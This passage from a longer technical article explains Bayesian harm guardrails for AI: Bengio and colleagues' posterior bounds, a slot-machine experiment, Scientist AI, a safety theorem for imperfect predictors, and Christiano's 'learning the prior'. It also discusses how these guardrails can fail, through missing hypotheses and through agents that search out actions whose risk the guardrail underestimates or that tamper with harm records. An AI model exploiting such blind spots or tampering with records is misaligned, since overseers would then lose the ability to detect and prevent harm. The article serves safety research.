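The second theorem allows observations that depend on one another, as they do when an agent's actions affect what it sees next. It relies on the fact that, if the data come from the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, that theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. For a coin drawn from the box of three, with a prior of 1/3, taking δ = 0.1 gives at least a 90% chance that its posterior never drops below 1/30.

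The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always in this set. The highest probability of harm predicted by any theory in the set is then an upper bound on the true probability of harm. In the example, the 2% hypothesis stays in the set as long as α is at most 0.02.

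The guarantee requires a very small α when there are many theories. With 1,024 equally probable theories, α must be below 0.00005 for 95% assurance. If the prior halves with every bit needed to describe a theory, a true theory of 100 bits has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰, and α must be below 4 × 10⁻³². An explicit mixture can store a weight that small, but representing it would barely reduce a network's training loss, as with the two-headed coin. Bengio and colleagues note that approximating the set of theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

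They also describe a case in which predictions cannot replace the posterior. Suppose the harm variable means harm has occurred under one theory, and means someone has recorded harm under another. While the recording system works, every observation is equally probable under both theories, so their relative weights never change. Their predictions differ only for actions that would interfere with the recording. A small enough α keeps both theories in the set, so if tampering is harm under the true theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

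#### A test with exploding slot machines

The paper's experiment uses ten slot machines, each with ten features that are either present or absent. A machine's average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, and there are 1,024 possible lists. The agent favours machines with high expected rewards, but any reward above a set limit causes an explosion that ends the episode. An episode lasts at most 25 choices, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail setting.

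A guardrail that averaged over the possible lists prevented all explosions at low thresholds but allowed many at higher ones. The guardrail from the second theorem blocked almost everything when α was close to zero, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values it performed about as well as averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even a guardrail given the true list allowed many explosions at a threshold of 10%, because a 10% risk on each of 25 choices gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

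The experiment therefore doesn't show that the cautious rule works better than averaging with a well-chosen threshold. It also doesn't test amortised inference, because 1,024 lists are few enough for a program to update the posterior exactly. Both theorems are about the exact posterior and have no term for an amortisation gap. Bengio and colleagues suggest amortised inference to make the method practical, and list the effect of its errors as an open problem. They ask how to correct for those errors conservatively, and how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

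#### The objection that the truth must be on the list

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the harm bound, accepts the proofs but argues that nobody can verify their main assumption, which is that the list contains the true theory. Verifying it would require knowing that the system's model of the world is adequate wherever it matters for harm, which is close to what the guarantee was supposed to establish. If the assumption fails, the bound gives no assurance, not even a weaker one. The note adds that the proofs need a countable list and a clear definition of harm, and it describes all three conditions as work still to be done, not as a refutation.

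For independent data, the 2024 paper extends its convergence result to the case where the true theory is not among the candidates, with the closest candidates taking its place. But a theory can be the closest in predicting ordinary observations and still be wrong about a rare harm, so this result does not restore the bound.

The standard defence is to make the list extremely broad. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that a correct model is on the list. It supports this assumption by allowing models of any length written in natural language, mathematics and computer code, which should be able to express every known scientific theory. A very broad list weakens the charge of circularity because it can include the truth without anyone having to identify it. However, a broader list usually gives the true theory a smaller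 prior, which makes the guardrail more cautious, and a practical network can consider only a tiny part of the list.

### Scientist AI

The guardrail is one use of a larger proposal. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. It has two parts:

- The world model is a network that generates causal theories, ideally in proportion to their posterior probability. The prior favours theories with short descriptions.
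- The inference machine is a second network that answers questions by approximating the posterior predictive. It can train on synthetic examples generated from the theories as well as on real data.

Scientist AI would therefore contain both a posterior network and a predictive network. A guardrail that used only the inference machine would receive the 2% average from the example. The 2025 paper presents averaging mainly as protection against picking one explanation arbitrarily. If two explanations are equally good and one predicts harm, the average is 50%, which is above any sensible threshold. Under the paper's proposal, the guardrail should also reject actions that are dangerous under only some plausible readings of its safety instructions. When such a reading has low weight, the guardrail needs either a very low threshold or access to the separate theories.

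#### What it assumes about the gap

To train the networks, the group suggests methods such as generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to generate objects with probability proportional to a given score, in this case prior times likelihood. If the training loss reaches zero, the network's distribution is the exact posterior. The group therefore expects more computation to bring the answers reliably closer to the correct probabilities, and regards this as a crucial safety property. Because the training examples can be synthetic, computation would be the only limit.

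Like the proof for log loss, this argument does not show that training will find the best possible network.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* discusses two kinds of error that can remain after limited training. In one, the network may find the right theory but get some details or probabilities slightly wrong. To handle this, the paper proposes putting a confidence interval around each probability and using a more conservative threshold. For instance, if the estimated risk is 2% but the interval runs from 0.5% to 8%, a guardrail with a 5% limit could block the action.

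The network may also miss a probable theory. The paper compares training to searching for mountains with only an altimeter, which is guaranteed to find them all only if the search visits every point. Bengio considers a missing theory the really serious danger, because it can make the guardrail confidently wrong about harm, while including a false theory only makes the guardrail more cautious. As with importance sampling, samples from the network do not show that anything is missing.

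The penalty for such an omission can be small. If a network drops the 2% hypothesis and gives the other one 100%, its KL divergence from the exact posterior is only 0.03 bits in the direction used for variational autoencoders. Training could instead draw theories from a separate, more exploratory generator. Bengio also suggests ensuring that the system considers every theory in the scientific literature. It could then miss only theories that people have also missed, though these might include theories about the hazards of a new technology.

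Another bias affects theories whose consequences are hard to compute. The world model may rely on the inference machine to estimate how well each theory explains the data, and the 2025 paper predicts that these estimates will be too low for such theories. It presents this partly as an advantage, because the system would use chemistry instead of quantum physics for large molecules. It is also a risk for a guardrail, because a correct theory of how an action causes harm could receive too little weight if its consequences are hard to compute.

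Researchers have tested the proposed training methods on small causal models in specific domains. The 2025 paper acknowledges that nobody has yet shown the methods work for theories too long for a small network to generate.

### A safety argument for imperfect predictors

The 2026 paper develops the proposal mathematically for a single predictor. The predictor takes statements x and y, written in ordinary language, mathematics or code, and outputs Q(y|x), an estimate of the exact posterior probability that y is true given that x is true.

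The training data separate facts from claims. The system would record a sentence from a flat-earth website as "this website stated that..." and treat the shape of the Earth as an unknown to infer. Users could then ask whether a statement is true instead of what a person would probably write. A second network, the Explainer, would propose intermediate statements that might help answer a question, and the predictor could average over them.

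The guardrail compares the log-odds of harm from releasing an answer with those from withholding it. In the example, if withholding leaves a 0.1% chance of harm and releasing raises it to 2%, the odds rise about twentyfold and the natural log-odds rise by 3.0. A guardrail with a limit below 3 would therefore withhold the answer. If the chance of harm was already 1%, raising it to 2% would increase the log-odds by only 0.7. The guardrail uses a forecast averaged over hypotheses, so an improbable hypothesis that predicts harm noticeably affects the comparison only when withholding is much safer.

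#### Assuming that the gap vanishes

Bengio and colleagues prove that confident errors become rare if, as training continues, Q approaches the exact posterior on all but a vanishing share of the questions asked in use. At one of their settings, an output of 0.4% would count as a confident error if the exact probability of harm were 2%. They assume that the amortisation gap closes on the questions that matter, and they leave measuring the remaining error to future work.

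The paper notes that rare questions can still have badly wrong answers. If an agent searches for actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates, questions about those actions become part of normal use, so the assumption has to hold for them too. The paper puts adversarial questions outside its scope.

#### Bounding the chance of a dangerous network

The safety theorem does not require the gap to close. It calls a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm above a set limit, as judged by the exact posterior. It then groups predictors into bands with similar training losses and proves that

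P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band under random starting weights. C is a limit on the factor by which training can multiply the share in any band. If R were 10⁻¹² and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. The proof only adds up the bands, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small.

The argument for a small C is that training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, so the loss does not favour networks that steer events. However, dangerous networks could still share some other feature that training happens to favour.

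The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where serious harm would require the guardrail to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. Independence would fail badly if one missing hypothesis caused all the errors. Suppose 1% of the predictors in a band give no weight to the hypothesis that a certain kind of flattery harms vulnerable users. Those predictors could be wrong on all 10,000 turns, in which case R would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of R can collapse if harmful errors hardly affect the loss, as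 in several examples from earlier sections. As a partial safeguard, they require safety-related questions to make up a minimum share of training.

Neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in a band would refute the claim that R is small, but failing to find any would not prove it. The bound also measures danger with the exact posterior, so it does not protect against a hazard that the prior and the data do not reveal. The paper reports no experiments and excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation.

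An appendix gives a simpler result for readers who doubt the assumption about C. The system becomes safe in the limit if the exact posterior would be safe behind the same guardrail and, as before, the predictor converges to that posterior.

### Learning the prior from people

A prior that favours short descriptions may still favour the wrong explanation. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed "learning the prior", which would use people's judgements of plausibility instead. A later account simplified the scheme and named it imitative generalisation.

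Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photographs stands on snow, but some huskies in a new, unlabelled set are on grass. A network could learn that a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, or that a photograph with a white lower half shows a husky. Both rules fit the labelled photographs, so the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. People would find the second rule absurd even if they had never heard of huskies.

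The scheme makes the rule explicit and has people judge it:

1. Search for a statement of beliefs, z, that maximises log P(z) + Σ log P(y|x, z). The first term is how plausible people find z, and the second is how well people who use z predict the known labels y from the photographs x.
2. Give the best z to people and have them label a random sample of the new photographs.
3. Train a network to imitate those labels, then use it on the rest of the new photographs.

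The final network trains on the same kind of photographs it will label, so it does not have to generalise from snow to grass. That generalisation happens in the first two steps, guided by human judgement. In practice, networks would learn to imitate people's plausibility judgements and predictions, because no one could assess every candidate z against a large dataset.

If people considered the snow rule 1,000 times less plausible, it would start with a penalty of about 10 bits. If it predicted the labels better by just 0.01 bits per photograph, it would overcome that penalty after about 1,000 photographs. As in any Bayesian calculation, the prior matters mainly when explanations fit the data almost equally well.

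The search also returns a single best z rather than a weighted set. A hypothesis with 2% posterior probability that predicts harm would therefore be lost unless z itself described that uncertainty. The scheme addresses which prior governs generalisation, but it does not by itself preserve the posterior that a cautious guardrail needs.

#### Obstacles to a human prior

The hardest problem is how to write z. It would have to contain everything useful that a network could learn from the data, in a form that people could understand and an algorithm could search for. Text is a poor medium for skills such as recognising a dog by sight. z could instead be a neural network with notes that explain what its parts do, but the notes could be wrong. A part that detects snow could be labelled "husky detector" and work as well as a real one on the original photographs. People would have to notice that it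 responds to the background and not to ears or fur.

Critics also doubt that people can supply a good prior. People are bad at assigning probabilities even to simple claims, and z might contain thousands of claims that affect one another, so nobody could judge them one at a time. Supporters reply that people would have help from AI systems and would only need to judge whether a change made z more or less plausible. They add that people could adopt a network's prior if they thought it was better than their own. Supporters concede that they don't know how serious the problem would be in practice.

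If z were too large for one person to use, the scheme would also need a way to combine the work of many assistants, or a debate in which AI systems challenge each other's claims before a human judge. Some commenters therefore ask whether the scheme adds safety or only makes those methods more capable. The reply is that it would extend those methods to questions whose answers depend on patterns across a whole dataset. Without it, people would have to search the dataset again for each question or trust an answer they couldn't check.

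Supporters describe the scheme as more a research proposal than an algorithm, and the husky example is a thought experiment. Even if the scheme worked, checking random samples of the final network's answers would limit its average error but could miss a rare, serious error.
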